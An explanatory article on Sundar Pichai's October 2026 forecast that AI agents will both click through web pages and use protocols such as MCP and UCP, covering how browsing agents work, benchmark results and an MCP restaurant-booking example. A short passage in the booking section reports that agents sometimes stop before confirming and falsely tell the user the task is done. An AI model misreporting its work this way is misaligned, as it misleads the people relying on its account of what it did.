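# Sundar Pichai's October 2026 prediction that AI agents will both browse web pages and use protocols

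## What Pichai said

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In October 2026 he said he expects AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person, to reach websites in two ways. They will click through pages built for human visitors, and they will exchange structured messages with websites through protocols, which are published rules for how two programs communicate. Southern (2026) reported the statement on 22 October in *Pichai Says AI Agents Will Click Through Pages And Use Protocols*, an article for the trade publication Search Engine Journal. According to Southern's summary, Pichai added that protocols scale better but will take longer to develop.

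An agent that browses can use an online shop as it is today, but using a protocol requires someone at the shop to build a connection and maintain it. Shop owners, publishers, public offices and others who run websites therefore have reason to ask how much of their traffic will come by each route, and whether the protocols are worth the work yet.

Southern does not name the occasion in his summary, but it was very probably an interview with the technology podcast *Sources*. The technology outlet TMTPost published a fuller account of that interview a day later on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易, *Gemini 4 Argon Token消耗量暴涨3倍，谷歌CEO首谈砍掉3.5 Pro内幕*, 2026). TMTPost reports Pichai's view that agents operating an interface as a person would will coexist for a long time with native protocols such as MCP and UCP. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for services to offer tools and data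 to AI applications; UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, covers product search and checkout by agents.) The subject and date match closely, but this is not quite proof, because Pichai gave more than one interview around then. He also spoke to Alex Kantrowitz for the *Big Technology Podcast*, in a conversation that was largely about computing capacity and the use of AI models to develop further models, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*.

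TMTPost places the remark directly after Pichai's reply about when Google Search and Gemini, Google's AI assistant, would merge. Southern and TMTPost both paraphrase the remark, so the wording examined below is theirs.

### Agents, APIs and protocols

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is done. For example, if a traveller asks for a train ticket to Leeds on Friday for under £40, the agent might search, find that the morning fares are too high, and try the afternoon. It stops when it has a ticket or has checked every train. A plain chatbot would reply once and wait for the next message.

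Pichai uses agents himself. The Romanian outlet Vremea Nouă's *Șeful Google laudă „angajații” care pot lucra „24 de ore din 24* (2026), citing Business Insider's report on the *Sources* episode, reports that catching up on the previous day's events at Google could easily take him an hour. Agents now gather and summarize that information for him, and he can look further into some subjects if he wants to. Other agents monitor how efficiently each product area uses Google's computers. People, including Pichai, still make the major decisions about who gets that computing power.

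He also values agents' ability to work around the clock. In 凤凰网's *谷歌CEO皮查伊：AI智能体的优势，是每周7天、每天24小时不间断工作* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Business Insider report, he describes agents that run continuously in the cloud and pick up a task where its owner left off. Such agents can visit a website at any hour, possibly while nobody is watching them.

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one service accepts from other software. A weather service might accept a city and a date and return the forecast temperature as a number, with no page, pictures or advertisements around it. Another weather service might require a latitude and longitude instead, so a programmer who wants to use both has to write code for each.

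Protocols spare programmers much of that repetition because many parties follow the same rules. For example, a person with a Gmail address can write to a person with an Outlook address, without any private arrangement between Google and Microsoft, because both companies run mail servers that follow the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. Similarly, a shop that implemented a shared checkout protocol could sell to every agent that followed it. The difference between an API and a protocol matters to Pichai's forecast because a company can publish an API on its own, but a protocol is of little use until a good number of companies have adopted it.

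### Four claims

Southern's one-sentence summary contains four claims, and they differ in kind as well as in how much they commit Pichai to.

Pichai's prediction that agents will browse pages is safe, because agents were already doing so before October. It adds that they will continue. His prediction that they will use protocols is similar and almost as safe, because developers had already published protocols for the purpose. Neither prediction includes a minimum share of agents. Both would be true if one agent in a thousand used a protocol and the rest clicked through pages, or if the proportions were reversed.

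The claim that protocols scale better is a comparison, so people can test it now, but "scale" is ambiguous. It could mean that the cost of each task stays low as the number of tasks grows, that an agent can handle many websites without special preparation for each, or that errors don't accumulate in long tasks. Protocols could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a request sent through a protocol might be quick and cheap but reach only the few websites that support it. Southern does not say in his summary which meaning Pichai intended.

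The claim that protocols will take longer to develop is also ambiguous, because "develop" could mean writing a specification or getting websites to adopt it. Writing a specification might not take long, and some are already finished. Adoption depends on a very large number of website owners who have other uses for their money.

TMTPost's paraphrase has the two methods coexisting for a long time, which suggests that Pichai does not see browsing as a stopgap until protocols are ready. The two comparisons could be read together as making that stopgap argument, but Southern's summary does not attribute it to him. If the methods do coexist, website owners will have to maintain both pages and protocols for years, rather than investing in protocols and giving pages little attention.

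Pichai gave no date in either account and did not estimate what share of agents' visits would come by each route. He also did not distinguish between kinds of website, although a bank, a newspaper and an airline might well choose different routes. Southern names no protocols in the summary. TMTPost names MCP and UCP in its paraphrase, but these may be the outlet's own examples.

Even if Pichai had given a date, it would have been hard to trust. By 龙's account, he told Kantrowitz that the surge in tasks for agents had not yet happened a year earlier, and that every company in the industry now wishes it had twice the computing capacity it had planned. The companies building agents did not foresee how quickly people would adopt them, and forecasts of how quickly websites will adapt to agents deserve at least as much doubt.

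### Other statements on agents and Search

Before October, Pichai had spoken about the importance of open protocols such as MCP in an interview with Forward Future, during a discussion of what agents remember about their users and whether that memory ties a user to one company. In June 2025, he explained on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology publication The Verge, how Google was turning its AI research into products. Founderboat's *AI beyond the internet* (2025) records his belief that AI will be bigger than the internet.

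During 2026 Pichai talked mostly about Search. On 7 April the podcast *Cheeky Pint* released *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai*. PPC Land reported that the interviewers were John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the investor Elad Gil. Marie Haynes, who writes about search, quotes Pichai's answer on whether agents will replace Search. He expected Search to survive in another form, as "an agent manager in which you're doing a lot of things." He expected many queries that now only seek information to become "agentic", with users completing tasks and keeping several going at once. His model for this was Antigravity, a Google product in which he already had several agents working for him.

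In May, Google used the developer keynote at I/O, its annual developer conference, to introduce WebMCP, a proposed open standard that would let a web page offer functions for an agent to call directly. PPC Land wrote that WebMCP was meant to replace the way current browser agents work, which relies on screenshots and the browser's internal tree of page elements, and called that method fragile. Google was promoting this alternative to ordinary browsing five months before Pichai said that agents would use both.

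After the conference, Pichai returned to *Decoder*, where the host, Nilay Patel, asked why the Search box and two newer Google products, Spark and Canvas, should not be a single product. Pichai agreed they would converge. He compared them to the notebooks that began in NotebookLM, a separate research tool, and then spread across Gemini. He thought users should not have to think about which product is running a task.

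*Google CEO Sundar Pichai Views Search Absorbed Into Agentic Layer* (Montti, 2026) reported on 22 October that Pichai saw the future of Search as an "agentic layer" uniting Search with Google's AI products. According to TMTPost's account on 网易, Pichai saw no need to force Search and Gemini into one product, because a layer of agents running in the cloud would share the user's personal context and carry tasks between Search, the Gemini app and Gmail. Business customers and private users would get the same model and underlying software, but with different context. Google already runs each agent task for business customers in its own small virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and is extending this to consumers.

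Alphabet reported its third-quarter results later that month. In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) concluded from the call with investors that traditional Search, AI Overviews (AI-written answers above the search results) and AI Mode (a conversational version of Search) were becoming one product. Pichai said AI features were producing the strongest year-on-year growth in search queries for five years (Kanchwala, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*) and that queries in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional ones.

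Most of these remarks concern the place where a person hands a task to an agent. Pichai has consistently held since at least April that this should be a single place run by Google. The October statement concerns what happens when the agent reaches a website, which Google generally does not own. Pichai has much less control there, because Google can redesign its Search box when it likes but cannot make a hotel chain adopt a protocol.

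### Google's interest in both routes

Google owns the most widely used search engine and the Chrome browser, and it builds agents on its Gemini models. It also backs UCP and has proposed WebMCP. Agents may well browse in Chrome and use protocols that Google helped to write, so in the future Pichai predicts, Google would do well whether browsing or protocol use grows faster.

According to Kanchwala, Alphabet's third-quarter revenue rose 25 per cent to $127.6 billion, and its cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in the company's filing, some extending past 2031. Spending on that scale makes sense only if people keep giving more work to AI.

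Rijo also reports that clicks on Google's advertisements grew 8 per cent in the third quarter, against 11 per cent over the first nine months of the year, while the price of each click rose 4 per cent. The slowdown has many possible causes and is not evidence that agents are already displacing human visitors. But Google earns much of its money when people notice advertisements and click on them, and an agent buying printer ink has no reason to do either. If agents take over much of people's shopping, Google will want a role in the purchase itself, which a checkout protocol could give it.

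Pichai may still be right. He sees more of how agents behave on the web than almost anybody outside Google, and he can bring about part of his prediction by building protocols into Chrome and Search. But Google sponsors protocols, which gives him an obvious motive to say that they scale better, so that claim needs support from other people's measurements. He has less to gain from telling website owners that protocols will be slow to arrive, since owners who believe him may put off supporting them. His word therefore counts for more on that point, though Google can also rely on its own browsing agents if adoption is slow.

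## How an agent operates a web page

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot press a button on a website by itself. A second program, which programmers usually call the client, controls a browser for it. The client sends the page to the model, then clicks and types according to the model's reply.

### The loop

Google's *Computer use*, a guide for programmers who build agents on Gemini models, describes the cycle an agent follows. The client takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. In one of Google's examples, the function is a click, and the inputs are two coordinates and a short reason: "Click the search box to type the destination." The client performs the click through Playwright, a software library for controlling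 browsers, then sends back a new screenshot and the page's current address. The cycle repeats until the model returns ordinary text instead of a tool call, or until somebody stops it.

Google gives the model twenty browser actions. They include typing, dragging, pressing keys, going back a page, opening an address, waiting and several kinds of click. A scroll moves the page 300 pixels unless the model specifies another distance. None of the actions is specific to any website or task, so the agent has to combine the same ones whether it is searching for a hotel or filling in a tax form.

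Along with an action, Google's service may return a safety decision, which allows the action, blocks it or requires the user's approval first. The developer's client has to enforce that decision because the client operates the browser.

After each action, Google's sample client gives the page up to five seconds to load, then waits another second before taking the next screenshot. Without these waits, the screenshot might show a half-loaded page. The client sends only still images, so an error message that appears and disappears between two screenshots never reaches the model. Gemini can also request several actions in one reply, which saves time, but the later actions then rely on a screenshot taken before the earlier ones changed the page.

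### Screenshot, DOM and accessibility tree

Google's loop uses screenshots, but a client can also describe the page to the model in text. Suppose a restaurant's booking page has a green button marked "Find a table".

A screenshot shows the model roughly what a person would see, including a button's colour and position, the photographs around it, and any pop-up that covers it. It shows only the part of the page that fits in the window. It does not show where a link leads or what a closed menu contains, and small print may be too blurred to read.

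The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, including parts below the visible window. The button is one entry in it, with its exact wording and technical attributes. The tree also contains much that the task doesn't need, such as invisible elements and code for styling and tracking, and on a large page it can run to thousands of entries. The client usually has to cut it down before the model can read it. The tree doesn't show how the page looks. A photograph appears only as a file address. A cookie notice and the button underneath it are both listed, but working out that the notice covers the button takes extra calculation.

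Scripts often add most of a page's content after it opens, so the DOM differs from the file that the website first sends. Slobodan Manic, a website consultant, measured the sites of 274 financial technology companies. He reported in Search Engine Journal's *Search And Agents Are One Product. You Only Need One Playbook* (2026) that 17 per cent provided no content to a program that did not run their scripts, while 99 per cent provided all of it once the scripts had run. An agent in a real browser runs the scripts, so it can use many pages where a simple crawler finds no content.

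Browsers also produce an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the DOM for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. In the tree, the button becomes a single line with its role, "button", and its label, "Find a table". The tree is short enough for a model to read easily, and it records whether a box is ticked or a button disabled. But it leaves out colour, pictures and most of the layout, and its quality depends on how carefully the developers built the site. If they made the button from a plain box with a script attached, the tree may list it as ordinary text. If the button has a magnifying glass on it and no label, the model may learn only that there is a button. Labels that a site's owner adds for blind visitors therefore also help agents.

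Developers can combine these forms. AIgazine reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used both the DOM and screenshots in one browsing test and screenshots alone in another. Supplying both gives the model some information that one form alone would miss, but also more material to process at every step.

### How the model says where to click

An agent that works from screenshots usually specifies a click by coordinates. Gemini models place every point on a grid numbered from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the screen size, and the client converts the numbers into pixels. Google gives an example of a click at 450 across and 120 down. On the 1,440-by-900-pixel screen in its sample code, the client multiplies 450 by 1.44 and 120 by 0.9 and clicks at pixel (648, 108). Without the conversion, it would click about 200 pixels too far to the left. Browserless, a company that runs browsers for other companies'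 software, says skipping the conversion is the most common mistake programmers make when they move an agent from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to Gemini.

Coordinates work on anything visible, including maps and drawings that have no useful entry in the DOM, but the model has to locate the target accurately. OpenAI tests this with ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark in which a model must find a described control in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 92.7 per cent, up from 76.9 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Locating buttons was a serious weakness until recently but is now a fairly small one. A correct location can still go out of date if an advertisement loads after the screenshot and pushes the button down the page.

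An agent can instead identify an element by number. The client numbers everything on the page that a user can click or type into, the model replies with a number, and the browser finds that element even if a late-loading advertisement has moved it. This method is less reliable when elements are unlabelled, when a page shows thirty identical "Select" buttons, or when scripts rebuild part of the page so that the old numbers no longer match anything.

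### Booking a table for four

Suppose Priya asks her agent to book a restaurant table for four on Friday 11 December at 7.30 p.m. The restaurant and its website are invented, but the agent uses Google's browser actions and follows the confirmation rules in Google's guide.

| Step | What the agent observes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty tab | Opens the restaurant's address |
| 2 | The home page, half covered by a cookie notice | Hands over to Priya, who rejects the cookies |
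| 3 | The whole home page | Clicks "Reservations" |
| 4 | A form set to two people, today, 7 p.m. | Clicks the party size |
| 5 | A list from one to eight | Clicks "4" |
| 6 | The form, set to four people | Clicks the date |
| 7 | A calendar for December | Clicks "11" |
| 8 | The form, set to Friday 11 December | Clicks the time |
| 9 | A list of times | Clicks "7.30 p.m." |
| 10 | The form with the right size, date and time | Clicks "Find a table" |
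| 11 | Free tables at 7.15, 7.30 and 8.45 | Clicks "7.30" |
| 12 | Empty boxes for name, phone and email | Types Priya's name |
| 13 | The name in place | Types her phone number |
| 14 | The name and number in place | Types her email address |
| 15 | All the boxes full, with more of the page below | Scrolls down |
| 16 | A summary, a box for accepting the terms and a "Confirm booking" button | Asks Priya to approve the terms and the booking |
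| 17 | The same page, after she has agreed | Ticks the box |
| 18 | The ticked box | Clicks "Confirm booking" |
| 19 | A confirmation with a reference number | Gives Priya the number and stops |

The agent goes through the loop 19 times, acting in the browser 16 times, turning to Priya twice and finishing with a report. If one of the model's replies included all three typing actions, the agent would need two fewer rounds. A person would make much the same clicks but hardly notice most of them.

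The agent is probably most likely to make a mistake at the date picker in step 7. Some calendars start the week on Sunday and others on Monday, and a booking for January would need another click to change the month. Some sites ask for a typed date instead, and 1/2 means 1 February in Britain but 2 January in the United States. In December a restaurant's website would accept either date, so the customer could get a valid booking for the wrong evening. Early agents often made this kind of mistake. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) attributes 57.7 per cent of the failures of Operator, OpenAI's first browsing agent, to wrong or missing filters and sorting. Operator often ignored the numbers and times in a request or entered the wrong range.

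The cookie notice stops the agent at step 2 because Google's default policy leaves consent banners to the user. If Priya has stepped away, the task may make no progress until she returns. An agent without such a policy could close the notice itself, but it could also click a link that the notice covers and get no response. Xue and colleagues found that agents took notably more steps on the tasks they failed, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-ups.

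Priya's restaurant doesn't require her to log in, but many websites do, and some also send a code to the customer's phone. In its sample instructions for developers, Google tells the model to ask the user before logging into any account and forbids it to solve CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from software. Google also shows developers how to add a function that hands control back to the user, for example when a site requires a security code. Some sites block agents regardless of what the user wants.

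Layout changes cause fewer problems for agents than for older automation scripts, which followed fixed instructions and broke when a button moved. The model looks at the page again at each step, so it can find the button in its new place. But Google warns developers that pop-ups, notifications and layout changes can confuse the model, and advises them to start each task from a clean, known state.

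The agent could also stop too early. It might fill in the form, never click "Confirm booking", and tell Priya that she has a table. Xue and colleagues list such incomplete steps among the common errors, and they left agents' closing messages out of the grading because these were so prone to false statements. The reference number at step 19 is much better evidence of a booking than the agent's claim. Mistakes also accumulate over a task this long, so an agent that is reliable at each click may be noticeably less reliable at the whole booking.

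### Google's browsing agents

Google's first public attempt was Project Mariner, a research prototype from December 2024. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* describes an agent that observed the browser window, planned and then acted. It ran in browsers on virtual machines and could work on several tasks at once. In one demonstration, it found a furniture order in the user's email and searched Taskrabbit for someone to assemble it. In another, it read a family recipe in Google Drive and added the missing ingredients to an Instacart basket. Google offered Mariner to American subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan.

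Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026 and directed its users to another product, Gemini Agent, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Mariner's method remained in use after the closure. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reports that Mariner relied on screenshots and that Google was moving many of its features into the Gemini API and elsewhere.

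Google first gave developers a specialized model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to Orgo, which provides computers for agents to operate, Google's list of discontinued models gave 28 July 2026 as the model's shutdown date and Gemini 3.8 Flash as its replacement. Google now uses general-purpose models for this, recommending 3.8 Flash for operating screens and offering the larger Gemini 4 Argon for complicated tasks. Both can control phones and desktop programs as well as browsers.

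Ordinary users get the same ability through auto browse in Chrome. Google's *The new era of browsing* introduced it in January 2026 for American subscribers to the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. The user describes a task to Gemini in a side panel. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) reports that Chrome then opens a specially marked tab, and the panel shows each step as the agent scrolls, clicks and types. The model runs on Google's computers, but the clicks happen on the user's own device, whereas Mariner worked on a remote machine. An agent in the user's own browser can presumably use accounts where the user is already logged in, which would remove one obstacle in tasks like Priya's.

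Google brought auto browse to Android phones in the United States in August, with confirmation prompts before certain sensitive actions (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). On 4 December it extended the feature to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). This expansion fits Pichai's view that browsing and protocols will coexist, since Google would have less reason to keep extending auto browse if it expected protocols to replace browsing soon.

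Google calls auto browse experimental and limits it to 20 requests a day on the Pro plan and 200 on Ultra, according to its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Twenty requests would cover most households' errands, but a business that wanted to check thousands of prices would have to build its own agent.

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT later that year. Operating a computer is now one ability of OpenAI's main models. GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced further improvements in November 2026. Anthropic added screen operation to Claude 3.5 in October 2024 so that developers could build agents with it, and its current Claude models can also operate screens.

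### How researchers measure browsing

Zhou and colleagues published WebArena, an influential early benchmark, in 2023. They built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a service for storing code, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to perform on them. To grade each task, programs checked the agent's answer or the final state of the site. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, completed about 14 per cent of the tasks, while people completed about 78 per cent. By January 2025 the model behind Operator had reached 58.1 per cent, according to gentic.news.

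The same model scored 87 per cent on WebVoyager, a benchmark that tests agents on live websites, and other developers reported figures near 90 per cent. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were that good. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and many of its tasks need little navigation. To show how easy the tasks were, the researchers built an agent that could only search Google and open one of the results. It completed 51 per cent of a sample of 100 tasks.

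They then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They grouped the tasks by how many steps a person needed, with 83 taking at most five steps, 143 taking six to ten, and 74 taking eleven or more. Priya's booking would fall in the hardest group. Each task started on a particular website, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every attempt from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The search-only agent completed 22 per cent of the 100 tasks it was tested on.

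Operator completed 61.3 per cent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3 per cent. The other four agents completed between 28 and 31 per cent, and three of them did worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The agents did worse on longer tasks. Their average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from the easy tasks to the medium ones and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Operator did well partly by exploring, and it used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. Some of the difficult ones took it as long as 44 minutes.

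Human grading is slow, so the researchers also built WebJudge, which uses a language model to pick out the important screenshots and judge whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, its verdicts matched those of human graders 85.7 per cent of the time. Changing the underlying model can change a score considerably. Operator scored 71.8 per cent when WebJudge ran on GPT-4o and 58.3 per cent when it ran on o4-mini, while human graders gave it 61.3 per cent. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, now asks everyone to use o4-mini and ranks automatic and human results separately.

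An agent's score also depends on the client the model runs in. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two clients, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The best result was 42.3 per cent, from GPT-5 in SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0 per cent of tasks in Browser-Use but 36.7 per cent in SeeAct. The same model may therefore do better or worse in another product.

Scores have risen quickly since then. AIgazine reports 92.8 per cent for GPT-5.4, which used only screenshots. Browser Use, which makes the client of that name, reports 97 per cent for its own commercial agent and points out that OpenAI did not publish its judge or its results for individual tasks. The highest figure is 97.7 per cent, or about seven failures in 300 tasks, as judged by people. It belongs to an agent named Hark, which ranked first in August 2026 on *Computer-use leaderboards*, a list kept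 by Yutori, another company that builds browsing agents. The benchmark showed that claims made in early 2025 were inflated, but scores are now so high that it can barely distinguish good agents from better ones.

Agents still fail many tasks on harder tests. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of 100 tasks on live websites. The tasks involved using forms, working with downloaded files and combining information from several places. GPT-5.5 came second, 12 points behind. Yutori also lists MyPCBench, whose 184 tasks take place on a computer with a user's history and logged-in accounts. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0 per cent of them perfectly.

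On desktop computers, which agents operate through the same loop, scores depend heavily on whether unfinished work earns credit. The best models now score well on the corrected version of OSWorld, a set of 369 fairly short tasks. R&D World (2026) gives 85.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and AIgazine puts the human reference at 72.4. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer workflows. Claude Opus 4.8, the leading model on Yutori's list in July, completed only 20.6 per cent of these in full. In September OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, but on a subset that needs no internet connection and with credit for partly finished work. Partial credit is useful for comparing models but means little for a restaurant booking, because an incomplete form does not reserve a table.

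### Copied websites and live ones

Testing agents on a copied website keeps the pages the same for every agent, whereas real websites change constantly. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier collection recorded on real sites, 47 per cent were either no longer valid or had an outdated solution. A copy also leaves out many of the things that interrupt agents on real sites, such as new pop-ups, bot checks and restaurant tables that sell out during a booking. Modern websites are hard to rebuild in full, so benchmarks that use copies contain only a few sites. Developers can tune an agent to those sites without making it much better elsewhere.

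All of that would make scores on copies too high, though automatic grading can make them too low. Xue and colleagues cite a comparison in which people judged that an agent using Claude 3.7 had succeeded on 55.1 per cent of a sample of WebArena tasks, while its success rate under WebArena's own rules was 30.8 per cent. A fixed rule can reject a correct result because the agent phrased it differently or reached it by another path. The rules also passed some failed attempts, and people agreed with only 79 per cent of the passes.

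An agent's score on copied websites may reveal little about how it performs on live ones. AIgazine reports that GPT-5.4 completed 67.3 per cent of the tasks in WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, which uses copied sites, and 92.8 per cent of those in Online-Mind2Web, which uses live ones. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and grading, so the 25-point gap can't be attributed to copying alone.

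Live benchmarks also have limitations. The OSU group replaces tasks that stop working, so scores from 2025 and 2026 come from slightly different tests. Xue and colleagues also left out websites protected by CAPTCHAs, because agents could not complete the tasks there, so Hark's 97.7 per cent success rate does not cover those sites.

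## How an agent uses a website through a protocol

Priya's agent took 16 actions in the browser to book a table because it had to work through pages designed for people. The restaurant could instead publish a short list of the requests its booking system accepts, in a format that many agents can already read. An agent could then send the date and party size and receive the available tables as data, without opening the website.

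### Protocols, APIs and structured data

The restaurant's booking system probably already has an API, since the booking company's own phone app needs a way to look up free tables. A shared protocol usually sits on top of that API. A small program receives the standard message, turns it into a request the booking system accepts, and sends back the answer. A company with a good API has therefore already built much of what it needs to support the protocol.

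Structured data is a set of facts about a page, written into its code in a standard form. Many websites use the vocabulary of Schema.org, a project that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2011. The restaurant can use it to label its address, opening hours and menu, so that a search engine doesn't have to extract them from ordinary sentences. An agent can also read the labels, which can help it choose a restaurant and may include a link to the booking page. But the agent still needs the page or a protocol to make the booking.

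Other protocols connect agents to each other. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a short file that gives its address and lists its skills. Another agent can then send it a task, and the agent doing the work can ask questions, report progress over several hours and return a result. Suppose a restaurant group ran an agent for large events. Priya's agent could ask it for a room for 40 people and a band, and the group's agent might reply that the band would have to finish by eleven and suggest another branch. Most websites have no agent of their own, so for now A2A matters less to them than protocols that let an agent use an ordinary service.

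### How MCP works

MCP is the most general of those protocols. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and the current version dates from 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, by two of MCP's lead maintainers (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026), gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version, with a new one planned every six months after that.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user talks to, such as ChatGPT or Claude. For each service it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that service. "Client" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section, where it was the program that operated the browser. The restaurant or its booking company would run the server, which is the program that offers the service.

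The full conversation stays with the host, and the restaurant's server receives only what the model puts into a request. If Priya has also asked her agent about her bank balance, the restaurant's server doesn't receive that exchange and can't access the bank's server. The model could still include something private in a request by mistake.

Servers can supply documents and ready-made prompts, but an agent acts on a service mainly through tools. Under the protocol's current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client requests the available tools with a `tools/list` message. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description of what it does, and an input schema. The model relies on the description to decide whether the tool suits the task. The input schema is a formal list of the inputs, with the type of each and whether it is required. A weather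 tool might have one required input, a piece of text containing a city or postcode.

The host gives this list to the model along with the user's request. When the model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs, the client sends them to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which can be text, an image, audio or structured data. Each MCP service defines its own functions, so one call can replace a whole page of form-filling by a browsing agent, which uses the same clicks and keystrokes on every website.

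Failed calls produce two kinds of error. If the client calls a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the model probably can't fix. If the request is well formed but impossible to carry out, the server returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation the model can use. In the specification's example, the model has submitted a departure date in the past, and the reply includes today's date so the model can choose another. On a web page, the same warning might appear in small red print beside a box, which an agent working from screenshots could miss.

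Until July, an MCP client and server began by exchanging introductory messages and could then keep a session open. The maintainers removed both steps in the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and a list of what the client supports, so a company that runs its service on many computers can let any of them answer, as with ordinary web traffic.

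The protocol no longer connects one request with the next, so a shop that keeps a basket has to give the model a code that identifies it. In the specification's example, a tool creates a basket and returns the code `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes that code whenever it adds an item. A browser does something similar with cookies, without involving the model. The specification advises shops to state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

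### The restaurant booking in tool calls

Suppose the invented restaurant runs an MCP server with three tools, `find_tables`, `book_table` and `cancel_booking`, and Priya's agent has a connection to it. She again asks for a table for four on Friday 11 December at 7.30 p.m. The model chooses `find_tables`, and the client sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
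  "params": {
    "name": "find_tables",
    "arguments": {
      "date": "2026-12-11",
      "time": "19:30",
      "party_size": 4
    }
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, a common way of writing labelled data as text. The first line inside the brackets names the general message format that MCP uses, and the `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. A real message would also carry the details of the version and client. The server replies:

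```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Free tables: 19:15 (t1), 19:30 (t2), 20:45 (t3)"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The whole booking takes four requests.

| Request | What the client sends | What the server returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `tools/list` | The three tools |
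| 2 | `find_tables` with the date, time and party size | Free tables at 7.15, 7.30 and 8.45 |
| 3 | `book_table` with table t2 and Priya's name, phone number and email address | A summary and the terms, for Priya to accept |
| 4 | The same call, with her acceptance | A confirmation with a reference number |

In request 3, the server uses an MCP feature that lets it ask the user a question before completing a call. The client shows Priya the question and repeats the call with her answer. The client can handle this exchange without the model, so the model runs only three times, compared with 19 in the browser. It runs once to look for tables, once to book one, and once to give Priya the reference number.

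The agent no longer has to deal with the cookie notice or the calendar. The schema can require dates in the order year, month, day, so the server can't read 1 February as 2 January. The schema can also reject a party of 40. But if the model mistakes which Friday Priya means, the server will accept the wrong date, just as the website would. Priya's best protection is still the summary she sees before she accepts. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it.

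Tools also limit the agent to the requests their developer anticipated. The restaurant's web page might have a box for special requests, where a parent can ask for a high chair. If `book_table` has no such input, the agent can't pass the request on, even if the restaurant could easily provide one. It would have to use the web page instead or tell Priya to phone.

Priya, or the company that makes her agent, will usually have to add the restaurant's server to the host before the agent can use it, whereas a browsing agent needs only the website's address. That setup is reasonable for a calendar or a company database that somebody uses every day, but less so for a restaurant that Priya will visit once.

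NLWeb, an open-source project that Microsoft announced in May 2025, gives a website one general tool instead of several specific ones. R. V. Guha, who also helped create Schema.org, developed it. A website that installs NLWeb can use its own content to answer questions asked in ordinary language, and it can draw on the Schema.org data that many sites already publish for search engines. Each NLWeb site also acts as an MCP server with a tool called `ask`. An agent might ask a recipe site for vegetarian dinners that take under half an hour and receive a list of matching recipes as structured data. This suits publishers and catalogues, whose visitors mostly want to find something. An agent would need other tools to book or buy something.

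### Buying something through UCP

MCP sets the form of a tool call but lets each service choose its own tools. One restaurant may name its tool `find_tables` and another `check_availability`, and the model has to infer from the descriptions that they do the same job. Shopping requires closer agreement because money changes hands, and both sides have to know what a total includes and when an order becomes binding. UCP, which Google announced in January 2026 with Shopify and several large retailers, defines these details.

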